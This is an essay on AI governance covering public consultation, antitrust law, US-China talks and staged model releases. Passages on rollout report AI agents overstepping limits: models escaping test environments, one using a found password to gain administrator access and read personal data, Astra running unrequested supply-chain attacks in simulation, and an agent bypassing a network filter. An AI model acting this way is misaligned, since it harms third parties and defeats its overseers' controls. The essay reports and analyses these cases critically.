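The EU's consultation on its Code of Practice lasted a little over eleven months, and California's working group took nine months to report. Both were quick for public bodies, but frontier models changed a great deal in that time. Organisers also have to deal with secret information, participants with very unequal resources, people who can't attend, competition law and rival governments.

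### A year of consultation and a year of AI progress

The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. It finds that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon that requires success 80% of the time.

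Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and a consultation takes twelve:

*doublings = 12 ÷ 4 = 3*

*growth in task length = 2³ = 8*

If the best model could handle two-hour tasks when the organisers sent out invitations, it could handle 16-hour tasks, or two working days, when they published their report. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 12 months |
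|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | About 17 times |
| Worked example | 4 months | 8 times |
| AI Security Institute, 80% success | 4.2 months | About 7 times |
| METR, since 2019 | About 196 days | Just under 4 times |

These figures are less reliable than they appear. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear right answer, and a 50% success rate would be too low for many jobs. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is where the worked example ends. The AI Security Institute focused mainly on hacking, and progress in other areas may differ.

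Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, but 14 points is a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and o1, which OpenAI released 21 months apart. None of the three metrics measures danger. A model that can work eight times as long is not eight times as risky, and a single new skill could matter more than several doublings.

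A year's delay also harms some kinds of advice more than others. A list of dangerous capabilities, a test or a threshold of computing power can become outdated when a new model is released, but people's views on how much risk hospital patients should bear don't. A government could therefore consult slowly on aims and let officials change the technical details quickly.

American agencies have long been able to issue a rule without advance notice, if they have good cause, and invite comments afterwards. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied a sample of 123 major rules issued without advance notice. The agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but for 26 of those they neither replied nor issued a follow-up rule. When they did respond, they often improved the rule. Consulting afterwards can work, but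 an agency has little reason to reopen a rule already in force unless the rule is set to expire. California's SB 53 takes a weaker approach, requiring the state's technology department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

### Information that participants cannot see

To judge whether a safeguard is strong enough, people need to know who attacked it in testing, how, and which attacks worked. A developer may withhold these details to keep rivals from learning how it built the model, to avoid helping future attackers, or to spare itself embarrassment. Outsiders who see only a redacted page can't tell which reason applies.

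In 2011, biologists faced the problem of sharing sensitive research with only the people who needed it. Two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that journals publish the work without its methods and that researchers with a legitimate need receive the full papers. Nobody found a practical way to decide who qualified and get the details to them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, the board changed its mind in March after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. The lesson for AI is to arrange secure access before anyone needs it, because there is little time to work out how during a dispute.

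Anthropic has tried selective access with Mythos Preview. Members of its consortium, Project Glasswing, use the model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure and share sensitive technical information. This gives defenders a dangerous tool first. But aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that only members can use the model. A company that decides who may see the evidence has some control over who can criticise it. An analysis in ProMarket argued in April that the arrangement could also violate competition law.

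A public body could instead let a small vetted group, perhaps embedded evaluators, see everything and report its conclusions to the other participants. Those participants would still have to trust the group, though they would have more reason to if they had helped choose its members. SB 53 modestly limits overuse of secrecy. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the originals for five years.

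### Who can afford to take part

A few companies with billions of dollars at stake will organise more readily than millions of people who each have a little to lose. The economist George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that officials run that regulation mainly for the industry's benefit.

Studies of American rulemaking suggest that business has more access and influence than other groups. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other groups. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent about four-fifths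 of the comments and accounted for nearly all the recorded contacts with officials before the agency published a proposal.

Neither study proves capture, because businesses may have sent better evidence or found real mistakes. But an agency that hears almost entirely from one side has trouble telling a real mistake from an expensive but sensible requirement. The early contacts matter most because public comments come late.

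Inviting more comments doesn't ensure broad consultation, because many of them can be fake. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had generated more than 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and one college student had sent 7.7 million against it. Language models now make it easy to give every fake comment its own wording.

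Participation can be for show even when the participants are real. Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), call this "participation-washing" and warn that a company can take people's unpaid work and use their presence to make a system look legitimate. One way to check is to ask what the company would have done differently if the participants had said the opposite.

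Frontier developers can also afford to draft legislation themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic was privately offering members of Congress a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would assess the most powerful models. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

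Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. An interested party can propose a good bill, but legislators start from Anthropic's definitions and exceptions, and a patients' group would need its own lawyers to offer them an alternative.

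Governments can pay for those lawyers. In 1974 Canada appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to examine a proposed gas pipeline through the northern Mackenzie Valley. His inquiry gave Indigenous and environmental groups money to hire experts and question the companies' evidence. He also heard from nearly 1,000 people at hearings in 35 communities. In 1977 he recommended a ten-year delay so that the government could settle Indigenous land claims first, and the government rejected the pipeline. The money enabled people with few resources to contest a technical case on its merits. But the inquiry took three years, enough time for nine doublings at a rate of one every four months. An AI regulator that wanted the same benefit would have to pay participants before a dispute began, so that they had experts ready.

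### People who are not in the room

Random selection works well within one country, but frontier models affect people almost everywhere. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change recruited 100 people from locations chosen by a population-weighted lottery. The participants deliberated online with interpreters and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit. The organisers showed that ordinary people on several continents can deliberate together, but there is little evidence that negotiators changed the summit's agreement as a result.

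International consultations on AI have often involved few people. For *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) sought views in rich and poor countries on when an AI system counts as a public good. Their survey had 37 participants from several professional sectors. Informed participants can raise problems the researchers missed, but a group this small can't show what most people in any one country think.

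The report by Stinckwich and colleagues suggests why the missing countries matter. An openly licensed model can still be out of reach if the data, computers and expertise needed to use it are elsewhere. A government in that position may care at least as much about access as about restraint. If it had a say on slow rollout, it might ask who would go without useful medical or teaching tools during a delay. Developers and American officials meeting on their own could easily miss that question.

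Later generations can't take part in a consultation, so someone has to speak for them. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the right to demand information and comment on bills. Legislators let the office lapse when the commissioner's term ended five years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. Public bodies that reject the commissioner's recommendations must publish their reasons, but the commissioner can't block a decision. The two cases suggest that such an office lasts longer when it has less power to interfere with the legislature's work. A commissioner also has to guess what future people will want, and both sides of the AI debate claim to know. Those who favour speed expect later generations to be grateful for cures, while those who favour caution want to make sure humanity survives long enough for those generations to be born.

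### When rivals agree to slow down

Developers who agreed after a consultation to slow down together might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. If competitors simply agree to fix prices or limit output, the agreement is illegal whatever its effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

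A court could see a promise among rivals to slow the growth of capabilities as a limit on output. A joint safety research programme that let each company set its own timetable would be much easier to defend. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories chose the wrong words. He says they could have proposed shared safety protocols, with delayed releases as a consequence.

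Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the ban, holding that a trade association could not defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more hopeful about AI agreements. According to Clubic, he believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects restrictions which a legitimate collaboration needs. His argument supports a short delay tied to a particular danger much better than a general limit on progress.

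A federal court in California may have to choose between these views. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, Huamani (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

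The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Three rival leaders praised Amodei's essay on the day he published it, but that may only show that each found it persuasive. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that week that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and the plaintiffs will want to know what else the companies discussed. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the three companies were reportedly planning an industry standards body.

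Amodei had anticipated this problem. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support", and suggested government mediation or a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Lehane and Altman said OpenAI needed no waiver to talk about safety. The two positions are compatible, because discussing how agents escape a test environment is very different from agreeing on when to train the next model.

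Officials from both parties opposed an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. He suspected that established companies wanted to keep newcomers out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law already allows it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. As of 17 September, none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

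Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by early October companies had approached both Congress and the regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. That exemption would protect companies only once Congress enacted it, and by mid-October Congress had passed no federal AI law.

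Agency guidance is the remedy with a track record. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats without breaching competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful template for telling rivals about model flaws, attacks and defences. The statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates, investment or the pace of development. Private plaintiffs can also still sue despite such guidance, although a court may find it persuasive.

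Companies have had less guidance on collaborating with competitors since the U.S. antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and the experts' answers are anonymous, so they are more useful for their arguments than as evidence of what the profession thinks.

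The European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a standard among themselves could likewise do no more than it required, because none would have to fear a rival offering something safer.

Congress could avoid much of this problem with competition law by passing a statute that limits the pace of development, because each company would then be obeying the statute and would not need a pact with its competitors. Competition law is therefore a good reason to involve government in decisions about pace, but it does not justify stopping companies from warning one another about dangerous failures.

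### The talks between the United States and China

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear ceding the lead to China. This fear makes consultation seem dispensable, and officials who share it will be reluctant to spend a year asking citizens about a limit that China hasn't accepted. They may also keep their negotiating position secret, which leaves the public little to comment on.

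The US and Chinese governments took a first step in September 2026, when their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". At a White House summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

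Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel would let each government alert the other directly to avoid a misunderstanding. The leaders met again in Shenzhen the following week, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after returning home but did not say what they were.

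A channel for quick messages between governments is useful but limited. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a message might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. Such a channel works even between governments that distrust each other, because both benefit and neither has to let the other inspect its laboratories. An agreement on how fast to proceed would need inspections, which nothing announced so far provides for. In the closest precedent, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check.

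The talks also leave out almost everyone else. Two governments could settle how fast the most capable systems advance without Europe or Africa taking part. Adding more parties might make a deal harder to reach. As a practical compromise, the two governments could publish what they agree on testing and let other countries use the incident channel, since an escaped agent could attack a network in Nairobi as easily as one in their own countries.

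### Better procedures or fewer participants

Supporters of consultation can answer that many of these difficulties come from starting afresh each time. A standing panel would already have its members, experts and security arrangements when a new danger appeared. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had something close to this since 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens chooses topics and calls randomly selected assemblies to study them, and the regional parliament must debate their recommendations and explain any rejection. Assemblies have dealt with subjects such as nursing care and housing, none of which involved dangerous secrets or changed much in four months. The Belgian experience therefore shows that a standing panel can last, but it offers little evidence of how one would cope with frontier AI.

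Members of such a panel who work with developers for years may come to see problems as the developers do, but replacing members regularly would lose some of the knowledge that made the panel quick. Fixed deadlines stop a company from delaying a rule by asking for one more round of comments, but they hurt a small charity more than a company with a full-time policy team, unless someone pays the charity's costs.

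The case for leaving decisions to governments is strong in emergencies. Only a government can examine classified evidence, negotiate with China and order a company to stop, and there is no time to convene a citizens' assembly while AI agents are attacking a network. But if a government stops consulting the public, company lobbyists can still reach it privately, while the people with the least access lose what they had. Governments can be slow too, as the lack of a US federal AI law shows.

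The argument for leaving decisions to developers is that they understand their systems better than any regulator and can act faster. OpenAI, for example, could pause its own training without asking anyone. The argument is weaker when several developers need to slow down together, because competition law may prevent them from agreeing to do so, even if each can lawfully slow down alone. Developers also don't bear most of the harm from a mistake.

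Better consultation procedures are worth trying for decisions that can wait a few months, such as how much risk to tolerate and who should bear it. A government should be able to act alone against an immediate danger, but its order should expire unless officials publish their reasons and hear from the people affected. Under any procedure, most participants won't be able to see trade secrets, attack methods or diplomatic positions. If a consultation can't give people enough information to judge a question, it should leave that question out, because their answers would make a decision appear to have informed public support when it doesn't.

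## Slow rollout: what can be delayed and how

A developer can wait at five points: before training a model, before using it inside the company, before letting it help build its successor, before releasing it, and between stages of release. A delay at one point does not prevent harm at an earlier one.

### Where a developer can wait

| Point of delay | Risks it can reduce | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
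| Before training | Theft of the new weights; faults that better data or methods would prevent; accidents during training | Misuse of existing models; faults that nobody can find until the model exists |
| Before internal deployment | Leaks, sabotage or break-ins by a model with access to company systems | Accidents during the tests that fill the wait |
| Before the model helps build the next | Hidden faults passing to a successor; progress too fast for people to follow | Harm from the model's other uses; progress made with older models |
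| Before release | Misuse by customers; attacks on software that nobody has repaired yet | Harm during internal use; theft of the weights |
| Between stages of release | Misuse on a large scale; problems that a small group of users can reveal | Misuse by the people admitted; leaks; copies of open weights |

The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, so delaying the public release would not have prevented it. Anthropic described similar accidents in its IPO prospectus. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four of its models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during work with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. While working on an impossible task, one model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another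 organisation's system, and read someone's personal data.

Even a delay before internal deployment might not stop a model from escaping, because developers use that time to test it. They can lower the danger by first testing it without tools or network access, but eventually they have to test it with them. Delaying before training avoids the problem because there is no model yet to escape. Staff can use that time to improve their security and training methods, but they can't study the model they are worried about.

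### GPT-2 and the release of weights in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer critical of Anthropic, points out that Amodei led the research team that built the model. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only a 124-million-parameter version. It released a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model on 5 November.

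Between these steps, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's articles on a ten-point scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the improvement came before the last step, which made that step easier to justify. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a classifier that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

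That result doesn't show whether the caution was unnecessary or successful. The stages did produce measurements that OpenAI didn't have in February, and they gave other people time to work on detection. But OpenAI's restriction protected the public from very little after August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

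GPT-2 was an open-weight model, so OpenAI could not reverse any of its four releases. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers open such models only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports. It warns that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

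A developer could first offer the model from its own servers, then give the weights to a few vetted researchers, and finally publish them. It can withdraw the model completely during the first stage and has some chance of containing it during the second. Before publishing the weights, it should test the model with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

This approach is weak because each developer sets its own standard. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. They cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If the gap is still in that range, a company that withholds its weights gives defenders some months to prepare before someone else's model may offer attackers the same abilities.

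### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can stage the release by choosing who may use it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The project began with 12 technology and security firms, including Apple and Microsoft, and soon added 40 other organisations, according to The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns*. Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in usage credits. Its researchers had already found that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in every major browser and operating system.

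TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, found about 2,000 flaws in its own products and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs in its Firefox browser, according to The Geek's *ИИ-модель Claude Mythos выявила тысячи критических уязвимостей в ПО*. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* says that many came from industries with few members in the first group, such as water, power, telecommunications and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

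Repairs were much slower. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines the public ledger in which Anthropic records the flaws it discloses. By early September the company claimed 26,153 findings but had entered only 2,736 in the ledger and listed 202 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number listed as fixed had risen to 217 by 11 November.

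These figures probably make the project look worse than it was. Mozilla alone reported more fixes than the whole ledger, so the ledger must leave out some of the members' work. Many of the 26,153 findings may also be mistaken, since Anthropic had already withdrawn 245. But the September figures still show fixes for only about 7% of the ledger's entries. Holding the model back gave defenders time, but many of them lacked the staff to use that time. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they have to check each report before writing a fix. A restriction like this should end when enough of the serious flaws have been fixed, regardless of how many the model has found.

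The restriction failed on its first day. A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside vendors, which had poor access controls, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Sociable. The group did not use the model for hacking, and Anthropic found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. But the staff and suppliers of any organisation with access could leak it. When Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200, it reached more of the people who needed protection but also made another leak more likely.

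Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. Project Glasswing therefore covered roughly the second half of a four-month delay.

### The Astra releases and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra in stages, by ability as well as by user. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and began the release two days later.

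According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were due to follow "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI planned to loosen those limits for some users through Daybreak, a programme for defenders. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* describes Daybreak as OpenAI's version of Glasswing. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

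A rollout stage of a few days can reveal a broken filter, but misuse by a careful attacker may take longer to notice. Limits on what the system can do are likely to matter more than these stages, because they stay in place after everyone has access.

They do less about what a model does without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The released product has its classifiers on, so these figures don't predict how often customers will see such attacks. But they suggest that an honest tester with access to the full model could cause one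 by accident.

OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because of a similar fault. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, September 2026). This is the clearest case here of a test that changed a release decision. The decision protected customers, but OpenAI's own staff had already run the model.

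OpenAI had handled dangers inside the company separately. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. These measures did not end the Astra line, and by late October Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was looking ahead to version 6.2.

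Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026). Mowshowitz wrote in late October that the model was still in its evaluation period. Google did not slow down much overall. According to Freedom Bunker, it rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents.

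### Anthropic's later start and 14-day wait

In November Anthropic announced delays at several earlier stages, and some reports confused them. Amodei moved the start of one model's pretraining, the long first training run, from November to January, so that model did not exist yet. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes these six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited the internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

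Amodei said the later start was meant to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its training data and checking whether new algorithms would make a model harder to monitor.

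Much of this is useful only if it happens before training. A thief can take weights as soon as they exist, and a developer that finds a problem in its pretraining data after training may have to start again. The figure of 18,000 is less informative than it looks because it doesn't distinguish trivial issues from dangerous ones. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

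After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could extend that wait.

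Slow rollout is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. METR, working inside Anthropic, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Tech Trenches notes that it applies to well-specified tasks. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that new models may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, and that a model could pass on to its successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

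A simple model shows how much difference a wait could make. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every *T* days, and each new model makes research *s* times as fast as the one before. If researchers have to keep using the old model for the first *w* days, the share of the cycle's research that they lose is:

*share lost = w × (s − 1) ÷ (T × s)*

The table uses a 120-day cycle. Its last column gives the maximum number of successive generations in a year if each model had to help build the next and training took no time.

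| Wait | Research lost if the new model is 1.2 times as fast | Research lost if it is twice as fast | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | No limit |
| 14 days | 2% | 6% | 26 |
| 60 days | 8% | 25% | 6 |
| 90 days | 13% | 38% | 4 |

A wait holds back little improvement when each model is only slightly better than the last, and more as the improvements grow. This fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating out of control. But a 14-day wait has little effect in either case, and it leaves little time to find a fault that appears only after months of use. The longer wait would be a real limit on a developer whose models had begun to build their successors.

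The exemption for safety work could weaken the rule however long the wait is. A method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt. It also has a strong motive to apply the exemption generously. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. Reuters sees the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 its chief executive recommends as a sign of pressure from investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

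### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when it has done enough work to start. Customers would not notice a delay for now, since the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updates to Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, offers some independent support. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the first training run of a new base model by over a month. According to NDTV, the company said it did this to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. It listed the delay among its business risks, warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

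A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The disclosure, as the blog and NDTV report it, gives no dates, so it can't confirm the move from November to January. It also gives only theft as a reason for the delay, while the essay adds alignment. Anthropic may have limited the prospectus to the reason that mattered most to investors, or it may have added alignment as a purpose later.

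The blog suggests that warnings from AI companies may serve as publicity, because they often come close to a product launch or a sale of shares. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay. But funds that follow the MSCI stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, as the blog acknowledges. Investors had also been able to read about the delay before the shares went on sale. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

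Anthropic could let an outsider check, since it has admitted METR, SecureBio and Accenture as embedded evaluators, according to Johnson. One of them could compare the original training schedule with the actual start date and inspect the records of which computing jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. Tech Trenches says Amodei assigns nobody in his essay to check those 14 days. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Intellectual property is a weaker excuse here, because an evaluator could confirm dates and job records without publishing anything about how the model works.

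### Who gets access during a restricted release

Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, of Anglia Ruskin University in Cambridge, argue in a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics* that restricting a powerful model makes misuse harder but concentrates power in fewer hands. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges* summarises their argument. They divide the ethical problems of AI into four:

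- Action: whether people can control what a system does.
- Access: who may obtain a dangerous capability.
- Authority: which decisions people may hand over to a system.
- Allocation: how benefits, burdens and power end up distributed.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the others and may make another worse. The two researchers therefore call slowing down incomplete but not wrong. Pausing a training run may help with control and access, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should let an AI system choose treatments, or who profits if it does. The framework is conceptual, and no institution has tried it.

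Project Glasswing fits their warning. Its early members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, which already had large security teams. Utilities and healthcare providers got invitations about two months later. Members could repair their own systems first, and every repair they published could help attackers against everyone else. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, told TechTarget that a published repair gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for exploiting the flaw. A hospital that installs updates slowly could be in more danger after a repair is published than before.

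Two facts weigh against the objection. Many of the benefits reach non-members; Mozilla's repairs, for example, protect anyone who updates Firefox. ITPro also reports that Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms in May so that members could share their findings with other companies, governments and the public.

The alternatives also have problems. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, hospitals would have had it, but so would criminals, who need to find only one flaw while a hospital has to repair them all. If the company had given no outsiders access, only its own staff would have had the model. Delaying release also concentrates power, and more so if the developer is using the model to build the next one. Delaying that internal use limits the developer's advantage, which is a reason to combine it with any long delay in release.

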